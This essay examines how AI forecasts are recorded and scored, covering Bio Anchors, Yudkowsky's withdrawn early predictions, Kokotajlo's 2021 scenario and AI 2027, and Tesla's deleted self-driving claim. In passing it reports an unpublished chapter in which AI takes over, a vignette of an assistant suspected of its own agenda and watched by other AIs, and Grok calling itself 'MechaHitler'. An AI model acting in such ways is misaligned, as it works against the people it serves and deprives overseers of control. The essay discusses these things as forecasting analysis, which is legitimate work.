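The 2018 talk was actually secret. A commenter on LessWrong recalls a private event hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would decide that AI was important to get involved in without also seeing that it was dangerous. Someone in the same discussion wished that people with beliefs they can't share would more often publish hashes of them. A hash is a code computed from a text, which the author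 can use later to prove what the text said.

AI Impacts argued that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish their forecasts, which makes the collected dates too early. In this circle, people who expected AI soon had a reason to keep quiet, which would make the published dates too late. But one listener's memory of one talk isn't enough to estimate how many forecasts are missing for this reason.

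### Why one report stood for the organisation

Outsiders could learn what Open Philanthropy believed only from what its staff had published. According to the CHAI researcher, Bio Anchors was the only Open Philanthropy timeline report with a median of about 30 years. Davidson's 2021 report, which used a different method, pointed to a considerably later date, and the model he published after ChatGPT pointed to a considerably earlier one. People quoted Bio Anchors because it had a clear number and a detailed argument that others could criticise. A colleague who privately thought 20 years more likely would have needed to write something comparable to get the same attention.

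Cotra's seniority strengthened the impression. She led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to an interview with her by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, she had already moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. Yudkowsky's rules would probably exclude this forecast as a forum post by an employee, although it is public and dated, and he treats her previous number as the organisation's.

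Buck objected that it makes no sense to talk about what Open Philanthropy "believed", because its many staff disagreed and changed their minds. He is right about the staff, but the published figure still mattered because applicants and other funders could respond only to the views they knew about. Judging a track record also requires holding a forecaster to a statement, which is easier with Cotra's report than with the varied private opinions of an organisation's staff.

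### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

People can be sincere but wrong about what they used to believe. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving readers an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asking how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Other groups were told that the war had ended differently, and their estimates also shifted towards the outcome they were given. The bias remained in a further experiment, in which Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

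Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original answers.

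Human-level AI has not arrived, so the Open Philanthropy dispute has no outcome of that kind. But opinion has shifted a great deal since 2022, and this seems likely to bias people's memories of their earlier forecasts in a similar way. Someone who said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably 30 years away but might come in 10 could honestly remember, in 2025, having worried that it would come in 10.

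Selective reporting makes claims of private foresight even harder to assess. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 privately had short timelines before ChatGPT. Afterwards, 20 of them say so, and 10 of the other 70 misremember and say they did too. An outsider hears 30 claims of foresight, a third of them false, and hears nothing from the 60 people who correctly remember having long timelines or the 10 who had short timelines but don't mention it. The number of claims happens to equal the number of people who had short timelines, but no one could know that without a record of the group's views from before ChatGPT.

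A scorer also needs the forecast's wording, date and probability, and people recalling a forecast rarely give all three. Karnofsky avoided most of these problems by pointing to a post that set out his views as of November 2021. He had given transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He now gives it a more than 50% chance by about 2031, and he concedes that the old figures may count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was. Readers can compare the two sets of figures, but neither can be scored yet.

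### Musk's email of December 2018

Elon Musk made a private forecast about OpenAI whose exact date and wording are known. Musk, a co-founder, left the company's board in February 2018. That December he emailed its leaders that, without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, days after Musk sued it.

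Musk's forecast applied only if OpenAI did not change dramatically, and it is unclear from his email whether that condition held. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. If that was the dramatic change Musk had in mind, his forecast was never tested, and a site like Metaculus would annul it. But Musk's standard was billions a year, so a single billion may have been too small a change. In that case the forecast counts, and if OpenAI became relevant, its Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Because the email's wording survives, people who disagree about the result can at least argue about the same forecast.

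Such an email is also good evidence of what Musk thought at the time, because both sides had copies and neither could easily alter the text or the date. The published emails are poor evidence of how often he was right, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and wanted to show that he had doubted the company and had agreed it needed far more money. An opponent has reason to release only the wrong forecasts. In the retention formula, r₀ is then high and r₁ is close to zero, so the recorded hit rate will be near zero however good the forecaster was.

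Releases by the other side help only partly. In November 2024 Musk's lawyers filed a selection that included a 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. (He gave no date or probability, so the forecast would be hard to score.) Forecasts that help neither side's case stay private, whether they were right or wrong. Suppose one side had made ten private forecasts, six of them right. If its opponent releases three of the wrong ones and its own lawyers release two of the right ones, the public record shows 40% right instead of 60%. A different selection could show 80%.

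## Yudkowsky's withdrawn early forecasts

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of bad timelines. He had published his own forecasts as a teenager and in his early twenties, and had later disowned them. Critics still count them against him, while his defenders think it unfair to judge him by what he wrote at 20.

### The dates he gave

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" on 18 November 1996, in a mailing-list message titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He used "singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human. His message gave no date for this, only an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two years later, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) offered what he called "a series of educated guesses" about life after the singularity.

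Yudkowsky gave definite dates in 1999. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes several of his passages in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). One is about nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky reported that Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, expected it around 2013, and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet, so he wanted superhuman AI to come first. Elsewhere that year he wrote, "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020; nanowar, before 2015." A seed AI starts out less capable than people and redesigns itself until it surpasses them.

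Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target of finishing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future" but describing how to change it. The target was his estimate of the deadline for building a seed AI before nanotechnology arrived, and he allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly. These two years are weak evidence of what he expected, because a target set to meet a deadline isn't necessarily a forecast.

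In July 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. In 2001 the institute's best guess was that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

| Statement | Written | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010 | 1999 | Wrong |
| War with nanotechnology before 2015 | 1999 | Wrong |
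| Seed AI surpasses people in 2020 | 1999 | Wrong |
| Nanotechnology leads to extinction by default | 1999 | Untested, because the technology never arrived |
| Finish a seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | 1999–2000 | A target, not a forecast |
| The institute's AI by 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong, unless the funding condition excuses it |

The funding condition is a poor excuse because the institute did not say how much money it needed, so any failure could be blamed on a lack of funding.

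### How he withdrew them

Yudkowsky's first retraction was in the wrong direction, toward AI being easier to build. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, which he last edited on 25 April 2001, he warned that much of the plan had become obsolete since July 2000. He had come to think that a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had assumed. The old plan could still serve as a fallback if the problem proved harder.

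In a later, broader retraction on his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". The page mentions a book due in late 2006, so part of it was probably written around then, before the 2010 deadlines had passed. In another notice, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* puts the cut-off for his writing on AI at 2006.

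Yudkowsky added notices to some of the old pages and stopped listing others. *Singularity Fun Theory*, dated January 2002, is still on his site with a notice that newer essays have made it obsolete. His page about the singularity lists neither *The Plan to Singularity* nor *Singularity Analysis*, but copies of both survive on someone else's site. He had allowed people to copy *Singularity Analysis* only in full.

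The oldest material is harder to check. A commenter on the *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of the 1996 essay from before 2000, by which time Yudkowsky had updated it. Another found that many links failed even through a web archive. If Yudkowsky named years in 1996 and changed them later, the copy from 2000 won't show the original years.

### Garfinkel's six examples

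Garfinkel published his post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 June 2022 (Garfinkel 2022). Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", written that spring, treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel worried that newcomers would adopt this view out of deference to Yudkowsky. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

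His evidence was six examples:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build superhuman AI, probably by about 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to build an AI that would improve itself and abruptly transform the world.
- By the early 2010s he treated the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive.
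- In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent choices to predict how advanced AI will behave.
- He had never publicly taken these mistakes into account, as far as Garfinkel knew.

Only the 1999 and 2001 examples are forecasts whose dates have passed, and Garfinkel called the next three "somewhat disputable". The 2008 scenario has not happened but still could. Garfinkel thinks it will very probably prove wrong, because progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. The examples about AI risk and coherence are judgements of how strong an argument was, so they can't be checked by waiting for a date to pass.

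Garfinkel called the list "cherry-picked" in its heading and wrote that a fuller review "would surely give a more positive impression". In a footnote, he conceded that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the author admits to it, but he hoped it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often pointed to his own successes.

Garfinkel did not explain how he had chosen the examples until a later comment. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away thinking that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He first planned to argue this, and used the examples that came to mind. Then he realised that they could easily be a biased sample, and he didn't want to spend the time on a full count. He also conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about deference, and that he might drop the coherence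 example.

Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast matters because it closely resembles his current one. Both predict that a new technology will probably soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky had also thought hard about nanotechnology and helped to found an organisation partly because of it. Garfinkel does not think Yudkowsky was especially young at 20, and he could not tell when Yudkowsky had dropped the belief. He added in the discussion that old forecasts are the ones whose outcomes we know.

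### The replies

The longest objection came from a commenter who largely shares Yudkowsky's view of AI risk. He compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays, and said that in high school he had believed any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode in a given year. He argued that critics could attack Yudkowsky's early opinions only because Yudkowsky had written them down, and he was confident he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism.

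This point about retention is fair, because most people's opinions at 20 are lost, so they will look better than a man whose early errors are online. The errors are still informative to the extent that overconfident forecasters make them more often than good ones do. If nearly every future expert believed something equally wild at 20, the nanotechnology forecast is almost uninformative. Garfinkel thinks it was very unusual, because few people of that age conclude that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and devote their careers to preventing it. His critics reply that this shows initiative rather than bad judgement. Neither side made the obvious check of comparing Yudkowsky with others who wrote on the same mailing lists in the 1990s.

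The commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's views from the 2008 debate and later, also objected that Yudkowsky still held them. Yudkowsky can't reasonably be expected to admit errors he doesn't believe he made. Garfinkel may be right about those views, but they remain disagreements until there is an outcome, and listing them beside two dated forecasts that failed makes Yudkowsky's record of failures look longer than it is.

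Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in a reply to Garfinkel that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and that people without embarrassing forecasts have mostly avoided bold claims. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but that his ideas deserved more attention than almost anyone's. Ngo cited as evidence of success how far the effective altruism movement had moved towards Yudkowsky's views, and a list of points on which the researcher Paul Christiano agreed with him. Both show influence, and perhaps good arguments, but neither is a forecast that came true. Garfinkel answered that originality and reliable probabilities are different things. That seems right. Ngo's best point is about which ideas to read, but the dispute was about whether to believe a probability estimate.

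Yudkowsky had addressed his early forecasts before Garfinkel's post appeared. He quoted his own 1999 dates for seed AI and nanowar in an imaginary dialogue from 2021, attributing them to "a certain teenaged futurist". He didn't defend the dates, but he objected to people who make a mistake in their youth and then argue that nobody else can do better. He also wrote that almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on such things, though commenters pointed out that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990. Yudkowsky argued that he had at least been plainly wrong, in a way he could notice. He thought that spreading the same bad guess over several decades would have looked more respectable but taught him less.

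He has a point, because a vague forecast often isn't scored at all. But he has since written that he thinks naming particular years harms his thinking, and that he has avoided turning his intuitions about them into probabilities. There are therefore few later dates to compare with the early ones, so anyone who scores his timelines will rely heavily on what he wrote before 2002, even if they don't want to.

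### When a retraction should count

A doctor who changes her diagnosis after a second test deserves credit for changing it, but the first diagnosis was still wrong. Likewise, a retraction shows what a forecaster believes now and may show that he has learned something, but it doesn't change what he believed before.

If scorers left out withdrawn forecasts, forecasters could improve their records by withdrawing any that had begun to look doubtful. Suppose someone has made 100 forecasts, of which 30 will come true. Before the outcomes are known, she withdraws 35 that will prove wrong and three that will prove right. Her hit rate rises from 30% to 44%, or 27 of the remaining 62. Metaculus avoids this by scoring a withdrawn forecast for the days before it was withdrawn, and a scorer can treat Yudkowsky's withdrawn forecasts the same way. His forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 then counts for the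 years in which he held it, but not for 2009, when he had long since disowned it.

Yudkowsky's retraction was less self-serving than the one in this example. He disowned everything from before a certain date, good and bad, and apparently did so while some of the forecasts were still unresolved. A blanket rule doesn't favour right forecasts over wrong ones if people apply it evenly. Someone who sets aside the dates he gave in 1999 should also set aside the credit for taking superhuman AI seriously in 1996, but his defenders tend to keep giving him that credit.

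A record of Yudkowsky's whole career should count his early forecasts in full, but an estimate of how reliable he is today should give them less weight, because people change between 20 and 40. How much less depends on what he learned. Garfinkel looked for a post in which Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology forecast had taught him about forecasting, but didn't find one. Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes mostly concern a different error, the assumption that a superhuman AI would work out the right values by itself. The 2021 dialogue provides part of the missing explanation, although it is more about his critics' manners than about why he expected nanotechnology so soon.

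A scorer should remove a forecast completely only if the forecaster never made it or if it depended on a condition that did not occur. This rule removes the target dates in *The Plan to Singularity* and the claim that nanotechnology would lead to extinction, but not the guess of 2010.

### Two lists and no total

Yudkowsky's hit rate is 0% on the two forecasts in Garfinkel's list that have known outcomes, and it would be 100% on an admirer's list of his successes. As with the emails that OpenAI and Musk's lawyers released, combining the two lists wouldn't produce a fair figure, because the result would depend on how hard each side had searched.

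### The olympiad forecast

One of Yudkowsky's later forecasts avoids this problem. In late 2021 he and Christiano, who expected AI to advance more smoothly, looked for a question that they disagreed on and that would soon have an answer. They chose whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave a chance of "at least 16%" and Christiano gave 8%. Christiano published both figures in February 2022.

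In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Whether this met the terms is debatable, because Christiano's summary referred to the conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI. The contest also required open-source code and proofs a computer could check, and neither company met those requirements. But the two men mainly disagreed about how good AI would be at mathematics, and in that sense the event happened.

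How much does this favour Yudkowsky? The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other gave:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

A reader who had considered the two equally likely to have the better probabilities should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. A reader who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour Christiano, but only by two to one. If Yudkowsky privately thought 40%, the ratio would be 5, but he can't claim credit for a number he didn't give. Neither did well in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

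Five such results in a row would bring the odds to 32 to one, but such a run is rare when each event has a 16% chance. If Yudkowsky's figures were exactly right on a long series of similar, independent questions, the event would happen on 16% of them, doubling the odds in his favour each time. On the other 84%, the odds would move towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. These shifts would cancel most of Yudkowsky's gains, so it would typically take nearly 90 questions to reach odds of 20 to one.

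A forecast like this also has to be recorded beforehand because the factor of 1.1 is so small. If no AI had won gold by 2025, Christiano would have earned a little credit for an unsurprising result, and probably few people would have looked for the forecast.

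## Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and the ones nobody remembers

Unlike the olympiad forecast, which gave one probability for one event, a scenario makes dozens of claims at once and can become famous for the ones that came true. The best-known AI scenario is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. At the time he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and he later worked at OpenAI.

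Kokotajlo wrote his scenario for an online workshop he and Katja Grace organised that June. AI Impacts (2021) invited people to spend two days writing "vignettes" (plausible future histories of AI) and to criticise and revise each other's stories. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, but he asked anyone who later held this against him to show a more accurate scenario they had written in 2021 in similar detail.

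### The claims for 2022 to 2026

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025) grades the claims for the first three years. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) covers all five years in an interview with Kokotajlo. The table draws mostly on these two reviews.

| Year | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and hype builds | Largely right |
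| 2023 | Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue recoups this in about a year | Largely right; OpenAI's annualised revenue passed about $2 billion |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Disputed |
| 2024 | Hype fades, and new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
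| 2024 | AI propaganda becomes widespread | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| 2025 | Developers make AI run longer before answering instead of making models bigger | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
| 2026 | Companies build these assistants by training models on games | Wrong; they used coding, mathematics and web research |
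| 2026 | The internet splits into rival political territories | Wrong |

Spicer found 35 claims for 2022 to 2024. By his yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. (His totals row gives eight and six for the last two categories, which is an addition error.) The hit rate is 73% if the ambiguous or partly right claims are excluded and 54% if they count as wrong. The share of claims that were fully right fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

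These figures are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He counted "the hype is building" as one claim, and an AI model he later tried on the same text found two claims he had missed. The reviewers also disagree. Spicer listed the absence of substantially bigger models in 2024 among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier said that companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo conceded the point.

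Spicer used the scale that Arb had applied to Asimov, whose hit rate was 44% excluding ambiguous cases. He warns that the comparison is unfair, because Asimov's predictions reached 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo's reached three at most. On the other hand, Kokotajlo did not fail on easy predictions, since all the claims that Spicer marked wrong went beyond what experts generally expected in 2021.

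The propaganda forecast matters more than its share of the count because most of the scenario's politics depends on it. Kokotajlo imagined that campaigns would train models to shift opinion in 2024, and that by 2026 the internet would be divided into four territories, with a conservative Christian coalition running its own email and payment systems. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong about this, but that the effect could be large and hidden because people who run bot farms don't publish data. His error about chips is clearer. Spicer found seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make AI chips, but none could make the most advanced ones.

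People remember the scenario as more accurate than this. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says, "He got it all right." The next paragraph lists the export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions, but the quoted sentence is easier to repeat.

Kokotajlo also left part of his forecast unpublished. He had meant to continue the story until it reached a singularity, extinction or utopia. In a comment after ChatGPT's release, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished 2027 chapter, and that his median AI timeline when he wrote the scenario was about 2029. He had found the takeover hard to write and wanted to post the rest first. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take more than 20 years had found the published part reasonable without noticing where it led. The published scenario stops just before the forecast's most extreme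 claims, so a high score for 2022 to 2026 doesn't test them.

### The other vignettes

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) reports that the organisation ran two small workshops where people wrote vignettes. It doesn't give the number of participants or stories, and it says that the public collection is only a subset. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) mixes that subset with mainstream entertainment and describes the whole list as incomplete. There seems to be no published count of the vignettes, so nobody can say what share survives.

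Three other stories from 2021 are easy to find, but only one, which its author posted as a comment under the invitation, has a clear link to the workshop. In this story, AI becomes good at generating persuasive ideologies on demand, small civil wars break out, research institutions fill with ideologues, and technology stagnates for many years. It gives no dates, but so far it has fared badly, for much the same reason as Kokotajlo's territories.

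In Katja Grace's vignette, which does give a date, a hand-sized disc called Pepi goes on sale in 2025. It watches and listens to its owner all day, offers advice, and on request sends emails, makes bookings and transfers money. Its makers train it first on recorded conversations and then to say things that people are glad to hear. As the public begins to suspect that Pepi has its own agenda, thousands of independently trained AIs monitor Pepi and each other.

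No such disc has become a craze. But assistants that carry out tasks online did arrive in 2025, and developers do train chatbots first on human text and then on human approval. An admirer of Grace could present her story as prescient by quoting the parts that came true and leaving out the disc.

In the third story, which appeared that September, Google's AI writes simple business software from a plain description, hedge funds quietly trade with AI, and eventually the world ends. Kokotajlo welcomed it as the kind of story he had hoped to inspire, and asked for dates. The author replied that he had left them out on purpose. Without dates, the story is almost impossible to score.

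No one appears to have scored any of the three. They are too few to show how the other participants did, and they may have survived for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### The best of twenty scenarios

Was Kokotajlo merely the luckiest of the people who wrote scenarios? Suppose there were 20 of them, and each scenario had a 5% chance of looking prescient five years later. The chance that at least one would do so is:

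1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

In that case a famous success is to be expected and is little evidence of skill. If each scenario had only a 0.1% chance, the result is very different:

1 − 0.999^20 = 0.02

The number of forgotten scenarios matters much less if each had a 0.1% chance of success than if each had a 5% chance. At 5%, 14 scenarios make at least one success more likely than not, but at 0.1% it takes almost 700, far more than two small workshops are likely to have produced. The swindler with the stock tips was certain to produce a winner because his letters covered every outcome, while 20 detailed scenarios cover only a tiny share of the possible futures.

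The argument therefore depends on how many specific, independent claims came true. If a scenario contains four such claims, each with a 50% chance of coming true, all four will come true about 6% of the time. With ten, the chance is about 0.1%.

Kokotajlo got many claims wrong, so it is fairer to calculate how often a scenario would get at least 19 of 35 right, as his did. The table treats the claims as independent and equally likely to be right.

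| Chance of each claim | One scenario gets 19 or more right | At least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 40% | 6% | 72% |

People who think Kokotajlo was lucky and people who think he was skilled may differ by only ten percentage points on how likely his typical claim looked in 2021. Thane (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, asks whether the best-informed people at the time would have found the scenario a slightly boring default. If so, each claim was more likely than it seemed to outsiders, and some of the credit should go to the people he was talking to.

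His claims weren't independent either. Popular chatbots, hype, revenue and useful assistants all become likely if language models keep improving. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked himself what obviously came next after a model that predicts text. His answers were a model that generates text, then one that writes notes to itself while working on a problem, and then several that check each other's work. Anyone who was right about the first step had a good chance of being right about the others, so very good and very bad scores are more common than the table implies. Kokotajlo also thinks he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

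The best reply to the charge of luck is to point to hits that didn't follow from that one premise. The strongest is probably the change from making models bigger to making them run longer, since a person who had simply extrapolated the trend of 2021 would have predicted ever bigger models. Others are the conflict over chips and the size of the largest training run in 2024, which he put at about 5 × 10^25 calculations. (A commenter on Spicer's post suggested comparing this with Grok-2, which took about 3 × 10^25.)

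Suppose the premise had a 30% chance of being right and four further predictions each had a 50% chance. A scenario would then have had about a 2% chance of getting all five right, and the chance that at least one of 20 such scenarios did so would have been just under a third. That is too high to rule out luck, but the result still counts in Kokotajlo's favour. The calculation also makes his record look somewhat better than it was, because it uses hits chosen afterwards and ignores his failures.

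Kokotajlo's challenge to produce a better scenario from 2021 is a fair answer to critics who never made a forecast. But it compares him only with people who wrote scenarios, and someone who expected 2026 to look much like 2021 had little reason to write one. That person would have been wrong about AI assistants but right that the internet wouldn't split into territories.

### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

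In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which he founded, published a more detailed scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI automates coding completely in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the scenario's claims about 2025 with what happened.

The team estimated a pace of progress for each of 15 numerical predictions instead of calculating a hit rate. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The team then averaged the paces within categories such as computing power and combined the categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, which the team summarised as roughly 65% of the forecast pace. It revised this first estimate in July.

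The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the team expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Some of the shortfall may be due to flaws in the test, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the problems it audited reject correct solutions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

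If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The team preferred to weight by category because it considers computing power a less central sign of AI progress than its share of the predictions suggests. This choice is reasonable and not self-serving, since it produced the lower figure.

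It was also unclear in one case what the team had predicted. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. For coding tasks at an 80% success rate, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the team's model. But the team had published a graph with the scenario that contained an error, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. The team reported both figures. A strict scorer would use the graph, because that is what readers saw in 2025.

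At 65% of the scenario's pace, what it predicted for the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65) and arrive in December 2027. What it predicted for the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This method works only if the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. The internet of 2026, for example, isn't 65% of the way to splitting into Kokotajlo's four territories. The team advises first checking whether events have gone in another direction, but that check is a matter of judgement and isn't reflected in the 65% figure.

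The grading also starts from the scenario's own text, so it can't reveal important developments that the team never thought of, which Finley calls misses. The team acknowledges that it made no predictions for several of the tests it now considers most informative, because they didn't exist when it wrote the scenario. One reader, who had understood AI 2027 to mean that companies would use their best models internally for months before releasing them, pointed out that the delay now seemed to be about a month. An author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

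The team commented on the vaguer claims but didn't score them. It judged that most were on pace and acknowledged that some weren't. For example, it had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the real lead at zero to two months. It also pointed out that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it published the scenario, so that claim was easy to get right.

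Other claims are hard to grade. The team had written that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, unless users provoked them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users' prompts and partly unprompted. The team called this a potential counterexample and left the question open. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected more generally that claims about whether a model really shares its makers' aims can't be graded until something goes wrong.

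It is too early to judge the central forecast, that AI will go from automating coding to superhuman ability in 2027. The team expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to tell whether this will begin on schedule.

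## Tesla's deleted promise and the decay of web pages

Reviewers could grade Kokotajlo's scenario because his text is still where he posted it in 2021. Tesla published a forecast about AI in 2016, and some customers paid thousands of dollars to benefit from it. The company took the page down in 2024, and people can still read it mainly because others had made copies.

### The promise of October 2016

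On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced on its blog that every car it was building had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprinted the announcement in full the same day. The hardware consisted of eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a radar and a computer 40 times as powerful as the previous one. Tesla still had to finish the software, and the new cars temporarily lacked features that older Teslas had, such as automatic emergency braking.

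This was a forecast, although Tesla worded it as a fact about its current cars. Nobody could know whether the hardware was good enough until software could drive a car with it. The forecast had no deadline, but Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave one on a conference call that day. *Hands at 10 and 2* (Brown, 2021) quotes him as saying that the cars had the hardware for "Level 5" autonomy, the top of the industry's scale, at which a car can drive anywhere without a human driver. Musk set a goal of showing a Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch, including the charger".

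The drive did not happen in 2017. In February 2018 Musk told analysts that he had "missed the mark", according to Green Car Reports (2018). He said Tesla had been busy with the Model 3, and that a car could have made the trip only with code written for that one route. He then said the drive would "probably" take place between May and August (Digital Trends, 2018). A lenient scorer might leave out the 2017 date because it was a goal, but the 2018 date was a forecast, and Tesla missed it too.

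A Tesla eventually made the trip in January 2026, eight years after Musk's first deadline. Hurd (2026) reports in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* that the investor Alex Roy and two companions covered the 3,081 miles in just over 58 hours. Roy says the car did all the driving, apart from one moment when he touched the wheel by accident. The trip doesn't show that the claim about hardware was true, because Roy's car was a 2024 model with a newer computer, Hardware 4.

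*Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Tesla Hardware Promises Were False*, a report on a Kentucky owner's suit, quotes Musk as saying in April 2026 that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is the software package that Tesla sold for up to $15,000. Hardware 3 was already an upgrade, which Tesla had given to buyers of the package when the 2016 computer proved too weak. By the company's own account, the forecast was wrong, but it took nine and a half years to resolve, and Tesla had deleted it in the meantime.

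### What is known about the deletion

The post disappeared from Tesla's website in August 2024. *Tesla deletes its blog post stating all cars have self-driving hardware*, published by the electric vehicle news site Electrek, reported the deletion a day later and added that every other post from before 2019 was also gone. Electrek found that copies were still available through archive.org. Rogelberg (2024), in *Tesla scrubs Elon Musk’s original brainchild manifesto from its website*, noted that press releases back to 2008 and financial filings back to 2010 were still online. Tesla did not answer her request for comment.

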